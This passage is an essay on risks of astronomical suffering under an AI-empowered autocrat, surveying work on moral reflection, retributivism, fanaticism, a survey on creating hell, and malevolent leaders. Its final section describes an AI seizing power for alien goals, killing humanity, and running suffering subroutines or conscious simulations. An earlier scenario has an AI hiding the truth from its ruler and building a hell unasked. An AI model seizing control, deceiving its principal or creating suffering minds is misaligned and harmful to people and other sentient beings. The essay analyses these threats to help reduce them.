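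Others questioned whether comfort makes people better at all. One commenter thought moral progress more often comes from hardship, and asked whether a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, and never matures unless he asks to, would grow into the best version of himself. The commenter read Herd as assuming that each day there is some small chance the ruler will make the request that starts him improving, so he is bound to make it eventually. But he might first make a different request that permanently sets him on a worse path. Suppose the daily chance is 1 in 10,000 for the good request and 1 in 1,000 for the bad one. The good request then comes first only one time in eleven, and giving the ruler more centuries doesn't improve those odds.

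Herd answered that his case does not require anyone's values to change. If people wish others well even slightly more than they wish them harm, they only have to tell the AI to make life better for everyone. This argument is easier to defend than his claim about purification, and it covers most human suffering, since a ruler who already hates seeing people in agony can end it immediately. However, it gives no reason to expect him to start caring about anyone he currently ignores, or to find the best future.

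### The hundred-mile walk

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse dispute the idea that reflection would lead to the best future. If it did, even a global dictator might work out what is most valuable, come to care about it and bring it about. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this. They think the best futures are a narrow target and that thoughtful people will mostly miss it in different directions.

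They compare reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever directions they choose. If they each walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction can leave them far apart. Present agreement about morality may only show that nobody has reflected for very long yet. A note to the essay models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. Reflecting for 10,000 times as long would leave two people about 100 times as far apart.

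This conclusion assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back. Suppose a view moves along one dimension in random steps, typically one unit long. After a million steps, it will typically be about 1,000 units from where it started. If every step also brings it 1% of the way back towards some fixed point, it will typically stay within about seven units of that point, however many steps it takes. In this model, the asymmetry claim is that reflection has such a pull on beliefs about extreme suffering and little or none on beliefs about what is best.

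The feeling of agony might itself pull people towards agreement on avoiding suffering. MacAskill (2025) considers a version of this idea in the collected edition of *Better Futures*. Part of being in pain is wanting to get away from it, so even people who deny that there are moral facts might converge on avoiding whatever minds are most averse to. He and Moorhouse find this interesting but insufficient, because people value intense exercise, sad films and other experiences that are partly aversive. These examples are good reasons to doubt that everyone would converge on a complete theory of wellbeing, but weak reasons to doubt convergence about extreme suffering, since nobody watching a sad film is desperate enough to give up almost anything to make it stop. Even so, the feeling of agony might affect only a ruler's attitude to his own pain.

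MacAskill and Moorhouse also explain why our current agreement about good things is misleading. People with very different values agree about health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once a ruler has plenty of both, he has to decide what they are for. Someone who thinks only pleasant experience matters might turn people into beings in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which would have very little value to someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what you want. Agreement that agony is bad has a better foundation, because people object to agony itself and not only to its effects.

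Social pressure also produces agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, when its president said he had received a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Britain pressed many countries to abolish slavery. Slavery is an evil, so some of our agreement about evils may also have come from pressure, which an autocrat would not face.

### Two hedonists and one galaxy

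Disagreements that survive reflection can be very fine-grained. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both become classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. Some candidates will be experiences nobody has ever had. The essay compares two people choosing the same experience, if there are no moral facts to guide them, to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

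Choosing differently matters because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, a few experiences probably yield far more value from the same resources than nearly all others. Suppose one hedonist fills a galaxy with something like musical rapture, and the other would have filled it with something like falling in love. Each may think the other's galaxy wastes most of its potential. But both would agree that a galaxy of people burning alive is worse than either, and neither would build it.

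However, one of the open choices is which things can feel, and it affects suffering just as much as happiness. Suppose the first hedonist thinks that only something built like a brain can feel, while the second thinks that any computer running the right program can. The first might simulate a million wars in complete detail on ordinary chips and see nothing wrong with it, while the second would regard this as an s-risk. They disagree even though both hate agony and neither has made a mistake in logic.

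People who reflect on their values must also choose how to resolve contradictions in what they want, how much to trust intuitions over simple theories, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. A ruler who trusts his intuitions will probably keep his horror of torture, but also any indifference he has to insects or software. One who prefers simple theories may extend his concern to both, but he may also come to accept a lot of agony in exchange for a larger total of pleasure.

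MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely if there are moral facts, but they expect the moral truth to strike most people as weird and even alien. People who learned it might not care, or might prefer not to learn it if learning it would make them care. The badness of agony wouldn't seem strange, because it is about as familiar as a moral belief can be. But the claim that a ruler's mining software is in agony, and that he has to rebuild his economy, could be as unwelcome as any claim in ethics.

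### Rulers who do not want to know

Many people don't want to act on what they would believe after long reflection. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of ethical thought you would see no reason to favour them over a stranger. Would you give the money to the stranger? MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people would reject the advice of their reflective selves, or see those selves as undesirably alien. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken, and a ruler could use a superintelligence in the same way.

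The adviser could still try to persuade him, but an argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may not convince him today. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

A ruler's unwillingness to reflect blocks progress both on suffering and towards the best future, but preventing suffering requires less progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish people who want some particular good thing, such as helping the poor, from people who want to do whatever is best and would change course if they learned it was something else. They think somebody must have the second attitude for the future to come close to the best, because hitting such a narrow target would otherwise be a coincidence. To prevent people from suffering, a ruler only has to want them not to suffer, even if he regards moral philosophy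 as a waste of time. He needs reflection only for suffering that he doesn't yet recognise or care about.

A similar difference appears in how he spends his money. Herd expects extreme wealth to make generosity cheap, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that selfish wants tend to be satisfied first. But they add that the remaining resources will go to whichever wants are hardest to satisfy, and these may not be generous. He might want ever more galaxies, shrines to himself or blissful copies of himself. They estimate that the world's billionaires, who hold about $16 trillion, could receive about $800 billion a year in real returns, and that they give away around $50 billion, or about 6% of those returns. This is weak evidence about someone billions of times richer, but it doesn't suggest that generosity comes to dominate spending as wealth grows.

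A ruler who spent 6% of his resources on others could probably relieve all the human suffering in his empire. If he spent the other 94% on shrines, he would achieve very little of the possible good, but the shrines themselves would contain no suffering. He could avoid most of the worst suffering without spending anything, by not creating it.

### MacAskill's 5–10% and the futures it leaves out

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill guessed that if humanity survives, its future will on average achieve under 1% of the value it could have. *Convergence and Compromise* argues against convergence, but some of its arguments made him more optimistic and moved his estimate closer to 10%. Further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

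Much of the optimism comes from trade, which an autocracy would largely prevent. Suppose most people want a pleasant society in the Milky Way, and a minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could take our galaxy and let the minority have the others, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. This can work even if very few people hold the correct view. If one person in a thousand would reach it after reflection, a world of eight billion contains eight million people who could bargain for it. An autocrat chosen at random would have only a 0.1% chance of being one of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore list concentration of power among the things that could prevent a good outcome. By this reasoning, the average for autocracies should be lower than the 5–10% estimate, which was not made for them.

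Losing trade would also remove one way to reduce suffering. If most people were indifferent to digital minds but could treat them well at little cost, a minority who cared could pay the rest to do so. Under an autocrat, that minority would have nothing to offer that he couldn't take. But a world with many powers also lets some extort others by threatening to cause suffering.

A future can be wonderful and still achieve only a small share of the possible good. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy and free, with little suffering among animals or digital beings. They argue that even this could fall far short of the best future, for instance because it is too small. A kind autocrat might well create such a utopia. The risk of the worst outcomes under him would be very low, though he might achieve close to none of the possible good,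 and Herd would count him as a success.

Most of the series leaves aside futures that are worse than nothing. MacAskill says that s-risks deserve serious attention and, depending on a person's values, might be the top priority. He still focuses on good futures, for three reasons. In unfinished work, he estimates that bad things such as suffering should count only about 4 to 10 times as much as good things such as happiness. He also expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and he thinks it is hard to find work that reliably reduces s-risks. He is "far from certain" about this conclusion.

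Some readers thought this left out too much. When MacAskill (2025) introduced the series in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, one reader replied that survival could be bad. MacAskill agreed with the main point, and added that a world which only narrowly avoids catastrophe is more likely to be going badly in other ways. Another critic objected to a model in the series because it treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, each between zero and one. Such a product can never be negative, even though people might spread suffering wildlife through space, neglect digital beings or punish wrongdoers excessively. In April 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum devoted a week to the series (Tremlett, 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*), Moorhouse told a reader that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument more focused, not because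 they thought such futures very unlikely or not worth attention.

The omission makes a large difference for an autocrat. Suppose a ruler has a 99% chance of achieving 10% of the possible good and a 1% chance, the lowest in Herd's range, of using every available resource to produce suffering. If an empty universe has a value of zero, the expected value is 0.099 − 0.1, or slightly below zero, with a suffering weight of 10, and about 0.06 with a weight of 4. At Herd's upper figure of 10%, it is far below zero with either weight. These sums exaggerate the danger, since a horrible ruler would probably not use every resource to produce suffering. But a small chance of the worst outcome can still cancel most of the value of a ruler who will probably be good, because even good rulers achieve so little of what is possible.

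### A kind ruler who counts only people

An autocrat could also create that much suffering without being cruel. Imagine a ruler who hates suffering. She abolishes torture and has her AI cure every painful disease. Eventually a hundred billion people live in her empire, all of them happy. But she has never thought of animals or computer programs as beings whose suffering matters. She likes forests, so she fills a thousand planets with wildlife, where most young animals starve or are eaten. Her economy runs on ten trillion digital workers, and 1% of them suffer because something like pain is an efficient way to steer them away from errors.

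That makes a hundred billion suffering workers, one for every happy person, though she would sincerely say that she had ended suffering. Anyone who thinks one such worker's misery outweighs one person's happiness must conclude that her empire is worse than an empty universe, even before counting the animals.

These numbers are invented and may be too small. In his reply to the reader who questioned survival, MacAskill pointed out that the sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and that digital beings could live in many places where animals can't. He expects them to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one in our solar system alone. If he is right, a ruler who ignores digital minds would be ignoring nearly all the beings in the solar system.

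The ruler's honest adviser can correct her if she wrongly believes that programs feel nothing, provided that someone can find out whether they do. If she knows that they suffer and doesn't mind, there is no factual mistake to correct. Public criticism, on which Herd relies, may not reach her either. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that much moral progress came about because mistreated groups protested, organised and went on strike, which chickens cannot do. Developers could also design digital minds that never complain. Such minds would depend on people to speak for them, and the ruler has no need to listen to those people.

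The philosopher Adrià Moret argues that even perfect reflection might not solve this problem. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a superintelligence that would do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret objects that this proposal would directly count only the wishes of existing humans. It would protect animals and digital minds only as far as those humans came to care about them.

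Moret asks what we would think of a version that extrapolated the wishes of only one person, the chief executive of the company that built the AI. The executive might come to care equally about everyone after enough thought, but most of us would not want to rely on that. He offers this as an analogy, but it almost exactly describes the reflective autocrat. Everyone else's welfare would depend on what one person came to care about, and that person would sympathize less with animals and digital minds than with other humans.

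Moret gives several reasons to expect non-humans to do worse than excluded humans would. People care most about those who resemble them, and they already inflict immense suffering on farm animals for taste. Digital minds are easy to copy. Wildlife reproduces without anyone's help, whereas suffering humans would try to resist or escape. It is also harder to tell whether an unfamiliar mind is suffering. He says this could happen without malice, for example if microbes on a badly cleaned spaceship evolved into sentient animals on another planet, or if simulations of human history were detailed enough to contain people. He claims only that the chance of such outcomes isn't negligible, and gives no estimate.

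Moret's alternative is to extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being, including new minds as soon as they exist. He rejects counting all the minds that would exist after the AI acts, because the AI could then create vast numbers of easily pleased minds and satisfy them instead of us. If the ruler's digital workers were included, their overwhelming wish to stop suffering would count directly, whatever she thought of them. Moret believes that including every sentient being would make s-risks from the AI's own actions almost impossible. It would also avoid the need for agreement, since nobody would have to persuade the ruler that the workers matter.

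He is less sure that anyone should try it. An AI designed to care about digital minds might create many of them and then misjudge what they feel, which would be worse than not creating them. People who want only human wishes to count might also react so strongly against the proposal that non-humans end up worse off. An autocrat would also have to give up sole control to adopt it, and she has little reason to do that for beings whose wishes she doesn't count.

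## The autocrat who wants others to suffer

The ruler who fills a thousand planets with wildlife doesn't want the animals to starve. If her AI offered her forests that looked the same but contained no pain, she would probably take them. Some people would refuse such an offer because they want the suffering itself. A ruler might enjoy it or believe that his enemies deserve it. Telling him that his prisoners are in agony wouldn't change his mind, because he wants them to suffer.

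### Desert and cruelty

Retributivism is the view that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself. People also have practical reasons to punish, such as deterring crime or protecting the public from dangerous people. A judge who cared only about those reasons would secretly release a murderer who had taken a pill that made him harmless. A retributivist would object that the murderer hadn't yet suffered as much as he deserved. She can agree with Parfit that agony is bad for the person in it, but she denies that it is always bad impersonally, because she thinks the world is better when a murderer suffers than when he is happy.

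In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), David Althaus and his co-authors note that most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive, but that most want to punish only a few serious wrongdoers and don't want anyone to suffer extremely or permanently. They worry that fanaticism removes both limits. By a fanatic they mean someone who is absolutely certain of his beliefs, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and will use any means to win. "Them" can include almost anybody; ISIS, for instance, murdered other Muslims for insufficient piety. If a fanatic sees someone as irredeemable, there is no obvious point at which he would think the punishment should stop.

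*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler 2025) defines sadism as a genuine preference for there to be more suffering, at least under some conditions. This definition counts retributivists as sadists even if they take no pleasure in the suffering they think is deserved. In the ordinary, narrower sense, a sadist enjoys hurting people. It helps to distinguish the desire for retribution from the enjoyment of hurting people, because reflection may affect them differently.

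Buhler also warns against counting behaviour as sadism when it only looks sadistic. A bullfighting fan may be thrilled by the matador's skill and not care about the bull. Sadism is harder to rule out when people send flashing images to strangers with epilepsy in the hope of causing a seizure.

There is also some experimental evidence for the narrower kind of sadism. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain* describes a study by Buckels and colleagues in which participants could blast an innocent opponent with white noise. Among those who scored high on a "dark" personality trait, only the sadists turned up the noise when they realised the opponent wouldn't fight back. They were also the only ones who would spend extra time and energy for the chance to hurt the opponent, although white noise is much milder than torture.

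People can also want revenge when it no longer benefits them. Buhler suggests that people who punished those who wronged them were harder to exploit, so evolution may have given us a desire for the punishment itself. In economic games, people take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again. This limits Herd's argument that secure power improves people, because an invincible ruler who wants suffering for its own sake may be cruel without any practical need.

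### How many people would create a hell?

A ruler with superintelligent AI might want to punish evil people forever. Althaus and his co-authors at first found such scenarios extremely far-fetched. They then surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the answers of 1,084. These participants had passed two attention checks, given a plausible age and said they had answered honestly. The researchers also excluded people whose answers were inconsistent, such as anyone who thought that 80% of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60% deserved unbearable pain forever.

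Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The other two were that the participant would, if able, create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and that the world should have such a system.

People often agree with statements they have barely read, so the researchers asked two more questions. One was how long the most evil people should experience extreme, unbearable pain, with answers ranging from "not at all" to "millions of years" and "forever". The other was what proportion of all the people in the world deserve unbearable pain forever. The researchers called a participant "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with a statement (at least 5 out of 7), chose "forever", and put the proportion at 1% or more.

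| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

On the question about proportions alone, more than half of the participants answered 1% or higher, and a quarter answered 7% or higher. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people.

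Wanting to create hell had a rank correlation of 0.25 with a standard measure of sadism and of 0.26 to 0.37 with several items about fanaticism. The strongest was with the statement that society should always uphold the participant's core principles, whether or not other people agree. These correlations are modest. Sadism, for example, is associated with only about 6% of the variation in how people rank on wanting hell (0.25 squared). Most of the people who said they wanted to create hell may be no crueller than others in other respects.

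The researchers give many reasons for caution. People answer abstract hypothetical questions unreliably, and paid participants often rush through surveys. Someone in a hurry might read the question about hell as asking whether they disapprove of evil people, and answer that they strongly do. Translation may have changed the meaning of some questions, and the online samples did not represent their countries. The Pakistani sample was the least reliable, since only 13% of it met the criteria for inclusion. About 51% of those who remained agreed with creating hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% also said that at least 1% of people deserved it. A stricter selection of 748 participants from all the countries gave similar but somewhat less retributive results.

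The researchers argue against dismissing the answers just because ticking a box is much easier than torturing someone. They point out that an autocrat with powerful AI might also only have to tick a box, because the AI would ask what he wanted and then do it. They compare him to the crew of the *Enola Gay*, who probably could not have killed the people of Hiroshima by hand.

The survey is poor evidence of how many people would build a hell, but it makes it hard to believe that almost nobody would. It is weaker evidence against the asymmetry claim, because respondents thought for only a few seconds and might answer differently after centuries of reflection.

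A hell for 1% of humanity would easily be an s-risk. Keeping 80 million people in agony for a million years would produce 80 trillion years of suffering, whereas the lives of everyone who has ever lived add up to only a few trillion years. This would take up almost none of a galactic ruler's resources, so he could still use nearly all of them well. A fanatic probably wouldn't, because fanatics object to much of what other people enjoy. Althaus and his co-authors mention a strict religious study group in Saudi Arabia in the early 1990s that banned its members from watching *The Smurfs*. A ruler with tastes like that might regard most happy futures as abominations, and so also achieve only a small share of the possible good.

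### Why intended harm may be the better guide

Althaus and his co-authors take a much darker view of past rulers' motives than Herd does, partly because they exclude accidental famines. They judge that ideological fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest intentional mass killings since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion and the mass killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They attribute the other two, Leopold's Congo and the First World War, mainly to greed and to competition between great powers, respectively. These ten cases killed 181 million people, 68% of the deaths in all 116 atrocities that killed more than 100,000 people each.

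They also classified who was responsible for the atrocities that killed more than half a million people each. Of the about 253 million deaths, fanatical actors caused 174 million (69%) and clearly non-fanatical ones 40 million (16%). Totalitarian regimes caused 60% and democracies less than 3%.

Much depends on which events the table includes. It leaves out the Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million people, because Mao's government apparently did not intend the famine. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse. It also splits the Second World War into three entries, though its compilers say that merging them would not change the main finding. They admit that they aren't historians and that no single cause explains any atrocity. Deaths are an imperfect measure of suffering. In recent decades the North Korean regime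 has killed a few hundred thousand people, but it has made most of its 26 million subjects miserable.

They exclude accidents because they want to predict the future. A list of all deaths would consist mostly of deaths from old age, disease and hunger, which aren't evidence of what anybody wanted. Technology has already greatly reduced deaths from infection and starvation, and a far more advanced civilisation could prevent most of the accidents that remain. What happens would then depend mostly on the values of powerful agents, so what they would do on purpose matters more.

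This argument is only partly convincing. A civilisation that can prevent accidental suffering might not bother, just as the kind ruler ignores her digital workers. A commenter on Althaus's earlier note, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, made a similar point about factory farming, a technology that made meat cheaper by treating animals much worse. Althaus agreed that technology doesn't reliably improve people's morals. But he replied that someone who is merely selfish will often accept payment to use a gentler method, whereas someone who values suffering is much harder to bargain with.

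Under an autocrat, though, nobody can bargain. A better reason to focus on intended harm is that someone who aims at suffering will cause far more of it with the same resources. A torturer can design every detail of his victims' minds and surroundings to make them suffer more, while a factory owner who neglects his digital workers still needs them to work.

A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that people can commit atrocities without much ideology. The Mongols, for example, didn't think their enemies were evil and just wanted an empire, so abolishing fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. The reply was that a pure conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer forever. The objection is good if we are counting deaths, but for s-risks the reply seems right, because a conqueror who has permanently won gains nothing by tormenting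 the people he has conquered.

### Would such a ruler change his mind?

*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes a 2023 podcast interview with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky warned that a world of capable AI systems doing exactly what people want would be "very scary". He saw no reason to assume that a head of state with terrible values would turn nice after becoming rich, powerful or even a digital mind. He also did not think it would be safe for an AI to do what its owner would want if the owner were better informed, because some people intend to do nasty things and would still intend them if they knew more. Others, committed to a religion, would want an AI "to help me promote that religion, not to help me question it".

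Althaus and his co-authors explain why fanatics in particular might resist. Extrapolating a fanatic's wishes, as Yudkowsky proposed, may not improve them. Someone who believes God has revealed the whole truth does not think learning more should change his beliefs. He probably wishes he were more devout and less troubled by doubt. When the world conflicts with his beliefs, he may try to change the world. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently did so partly to make predictions in the Torah come true.

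The main example is the leader of a theocratic state who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people and sponsored terrorists around the world. He has allowed guards to rape female political prisoners before their executions to ensure their damnation. His AI sincerely tries to serve his deepest preferences. To correct his beliefs, it would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. Most people find it painful to admit even small mistakes, and admitting this one would destroy everything that gave his life meaning. Judging by how he has lived, he cares much more about enforcing his religion than about finding out whether it is true. An AI trying to serve him might well keep the truth from him and reshape the world to match his beliefs.

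Such an AI might build a hell without being asked. Aquinas wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked", and a ruler who had read him might expect to see the damned from his paradise. Althaus and his colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed that people build a hell, and say most believers would consider it blasphemous, because Christianity and Islam both reserve that judgement for God. They think the danger comes from confused or self-serving readings of scripture. This is very speculative, but in an autocracy it would be enough for the ruler to read scripture that way.

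Yudkowsky once suggested, more hopefully, that building a superintelligence that does what its makers intend might require so much humility that even terrorists who succeeded would include everyone's wishes rather than dictate their own commandments. But a fanatical group could steal the technology without acquiring the humility, and building nuclear weapons did not make the Soviet Union noticeably more open-minded.

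Sadists are less predictable. In his earlier note, Althaus says that some people with cruel urges dislike them and would remove them if they could, while others endorse them and see empathy as weakness. He doesn't know how many belong to each group. A ruler who hated his own sadism could ask his AI to cure it, and might do so within a day of taking power, but one who was proud of it could ask the AI to preserve or strengthen it.

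The fanatic still seems more dangerous to me than the sadist, because he probably wants more suffering. A sadist who only wants to enjoy himself might be satisfied with a few victims, but a fanatic may feel that justice requires him to punish every wrongdoer in the galaxy.

### Mistakes and grudges

An optimist could reply that these cruel values depend on errors. Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people into confessing to treason that had never happened. Nazi propaganda told Germans lies about Jews. Someone who learned the truth would have to conclude, by the retributivist's own standards, that the victims deserved no punishment. Grudges also tend to fade, as Herd expects them to, and after ten thousand years a ruler might struggle to remember why he was angry.

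This reply covers a great deal of historical cruelty. The ruler can remain a retributivist and only has to discover that his prisoners are innocent, but he must be willing to find out. Althaus and his co-authors suggest telling a fanatic that if he is right, more knowledge can only vindicate him. They aren't confident this would work, because fanatics are skilled at fitting contrary evidence into their existing beliefs.

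Even a ruler who knew all the facts might still want to punish some people. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* by describing a fantasy in which he keeps Hitler paralysed and in agony. Sapolsky knows what Hitler did, so correcting his facts about Hitler would not remove the wish. His view of human behaviour restrains him, and he is adamant that he would never want to act on the fantasy.

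Althaus and his co-authors reject retributivism partly because they think nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve anything. If they are right, retributivism depends on a mistake that reflective people might recognize. But many philosophers are *compatibilists*, who think people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes determined them, and some compatibilists also believe in desert. Philosophers who knew the relevant arguments have disagreed about this for centuries, so I wouldn't count on a ruler settling it correctly.

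Reflection might do more to limit retributivism than to abolish it. Most retributivists think a punishment should be in proportion to the crime, and endless agony is out of proportion to anything a person can do in one lifetime. Suppose a ruler decided that Hitler deserved a year of agony for each of the six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. That would be terrible, but six million years of suffering is less than a ten-millionth of the 80 trillion in the example above. Retributivism becomes an s-risk mainly when the ruler condemns a great many people or refuses to let the punishment end. A reflective retributivist might give up both while still believing that a few people deserve to suffer.

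A sadist may know exactly what his victims feel and enjoy it for that reason, without being mistaken about anything. According to one philosophical argument, this is impossible because fully understanding someone's agony requires representing it to yourself as it feels from the inside, and nobody can be in favour of a feeling like that while having it. That may be right, but a sadist who wants to keep enjoying his victims' suffering could avoid the problem by understanding it slightly less than fully.

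The timing of the ruler's reflection may matter even more than the philosophy. The reply depends on him reflecting before he acts, or at least being able to undo what he has done. If he builds the prison in his first year and has second thoughts after a thousand, 80 million people will have suffered a total of 80 billion person-years. A fanatic who regards doubt as a temptation may also expect to weaken, and could order his AI to keep the prison running whatever he says later.

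So the optimist is probably right that many cruel rulers would become less cruel if they reflected enough and early enough. Reflection would help most with rulers who have false beliefs about their victims, less with those who have carefully considered views about what people deserve, and perhaps not at all with a contented sadist.

### How cruel people come to power

How much this matters depends on how often cruel people gain power. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that they often do. They add sadism to the dark triad and describe as malevolent anyone who scores very high on at least some of the four traits. Their examples include Hitler, Mao, Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and Ceaușescu. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and, according to Albert Speer, watched the film of their deaths over and over. Mao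 enjoyed watching torture and imitating the victims.

Machiavellian and narcissistic people often crave power and fame, and some of their traits may help them get both. The most dangerous ones are also hard to spot, because psychologists mostly study people who have committed crimes or sought treatment, and a malevolent person with good self-control does neither. He may even pass for a selfless visionary, as many dictators have.

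Althaus and Baumann think that revolutions and instability help malevolent people rise to power, and that democracies probably select for more trustworthy and benevolent leaders. They point out that if rulers were chosen by lottery or by birth, malevolence would be as common among them as among everyone else, which may be better than letting people compete ruthlessly for power.

Althaus and Baumann caution that this evidence has limits. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in leaders who did good. Ideology or instability may explain the atrocities better than personality does. Some autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius, seem to have been fairly benevolent. Althaus and Baumann also call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader risks, such as war between great powers, "fairly weak".

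Fanatics have a mixed record of gaining power. Althaus and his co-authors estimate very roughly that 500 million to a billion people, or 6–12% of humanity, hold fanatical views. But they count only three authoritarian states that such ideologies clearly govern (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), with about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. Fanatics make poor allies and reject useful evidence. The Nazis, for example, drove out many of their best scientists. But most fanatical rulers seem to have seized power through coups or revolutions, and AI could make a coup much easier by removing the need for a large following. Althaus and his co-authors conclude that the worst futures may come from people like these using obedient AI, rather than from AI that has escaped human control.

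### The only vote

If one person in a hundred would run a torture prison for its own sake, and such people are ten times as likely as anyone else to become the world's autocrat, the chance that the autocrat is one of them is about 9%. If everyone voted on whether to allow torture prisons, the same people would lose by 99 to 1. The asymmetry claim could therefore be true of nearly everyone and still offer little protection under an autocracy, because the outcome depends on whether it is true of the autocrat.

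A cruel minority could do harm even in a democracy. Althaus and his co-authors think that collective decisions would probably block the worst outcomes, but that fanatics could still use their votes to bargain for harmful concessions. Dividing up the universe and letting everyone do as they liked with their share would be riskier. MacAskill once floated the idea of giving each of ten billion people perhaps a thousand galaxies and letting them trade. If 1% of those people wanted to build torture prisons, they would together own 100 billion galaxies in which to do it.

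Althaus and his co-authors suggest, as a remedy, a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. They think it might be the most important provision in any constitution for a world with superintelligent AI. People could pass such a law without agreeing on what the best future is, and the majority would outvote the few who objected. Under an autocracy, the law would need the consent of the autocrat, whom it is meant to restrain.

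## The AI that does not care about people

An AI might seize power for a goal that has nothing to do with anyone's welfare, whereas a fanatic who tortures his enemies cares what happens to them. The usual example is an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who gives priority to preventing suffering, uses it in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014, last updated 2019). He warns that the example is almost certainly too simple, because a real AI may not have one precisely defined goal. It is still useful because paperclips are so remote from human values that any good or harm in a future this AI controlled would be accidental.

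The AI could kill people without hating them. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that the AI could burn the biosphere for energy, and that enclosing the sun to collect sunlight would freeze Earth. Killing everyone would also stop people from building a second superintelligence to compete with the first. Soares compares us to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Some horses remain because people enjoy having them around, but an AI that wants only paperclips would have no such reason to keep people.

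A universe of paperclips would achieve almost none of the possible good. If the AI left people a reserve with a billionth of its resources, even a perfect reserve would achieve only about a billionth of the possible good, assuming value grows in proportion to resources. By comparison, MacAskill expects an average of 5–10% if humanity survives.

As Davidson argued, an AI with alien values would have no reason to want suffering for its own sake. A paperclip maker wouldn't build torture prisons unless it had rivals to threaten, because they use up metal and energy. The lack of torture has little to do with the asymmetry claim, since the AI has not come to agree with us about anything, and reflection wouldn't change that.

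### Suffering that nobody wants

Such an AI could still cause suffering as a by-product. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe two main ways this could happen. One is through *suffering subroutines*, which are programs or robots that suffer while doing the AI's work. Pain guides animals away from damage, and its evolution suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI might build workers that feel pain for the same reason. People also evolved empathy, but the reasons they did may not apply to an AI that rules alone and doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

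These workers might feel distress but never joy. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking. Positive emotions, she proposes, encourage play and exploration, which build up an individual's skills, friendships and possessions. An AI that supplied everything its workers needed would have little use for workers who built up their own resources. If the hypothesis is right, we can't count on some workers' happiness to offset others' suffering.

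The other way is *mind crime*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating minds inside a computer. To study human psychology, an AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in different situations, and then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common intelligent aliens are, and the simulation could repeat the suffering of wild animals. Tomasik adds that the AI might keep living specimens for laboratory experiments when it destroyed the rest of the biosphere.

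All this could be a tiny part of the AI's economy and still be an s-risk. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If the AI spent a billionth of that star's energy on painful simulations, it could simulate 10<sup>16</sup> minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

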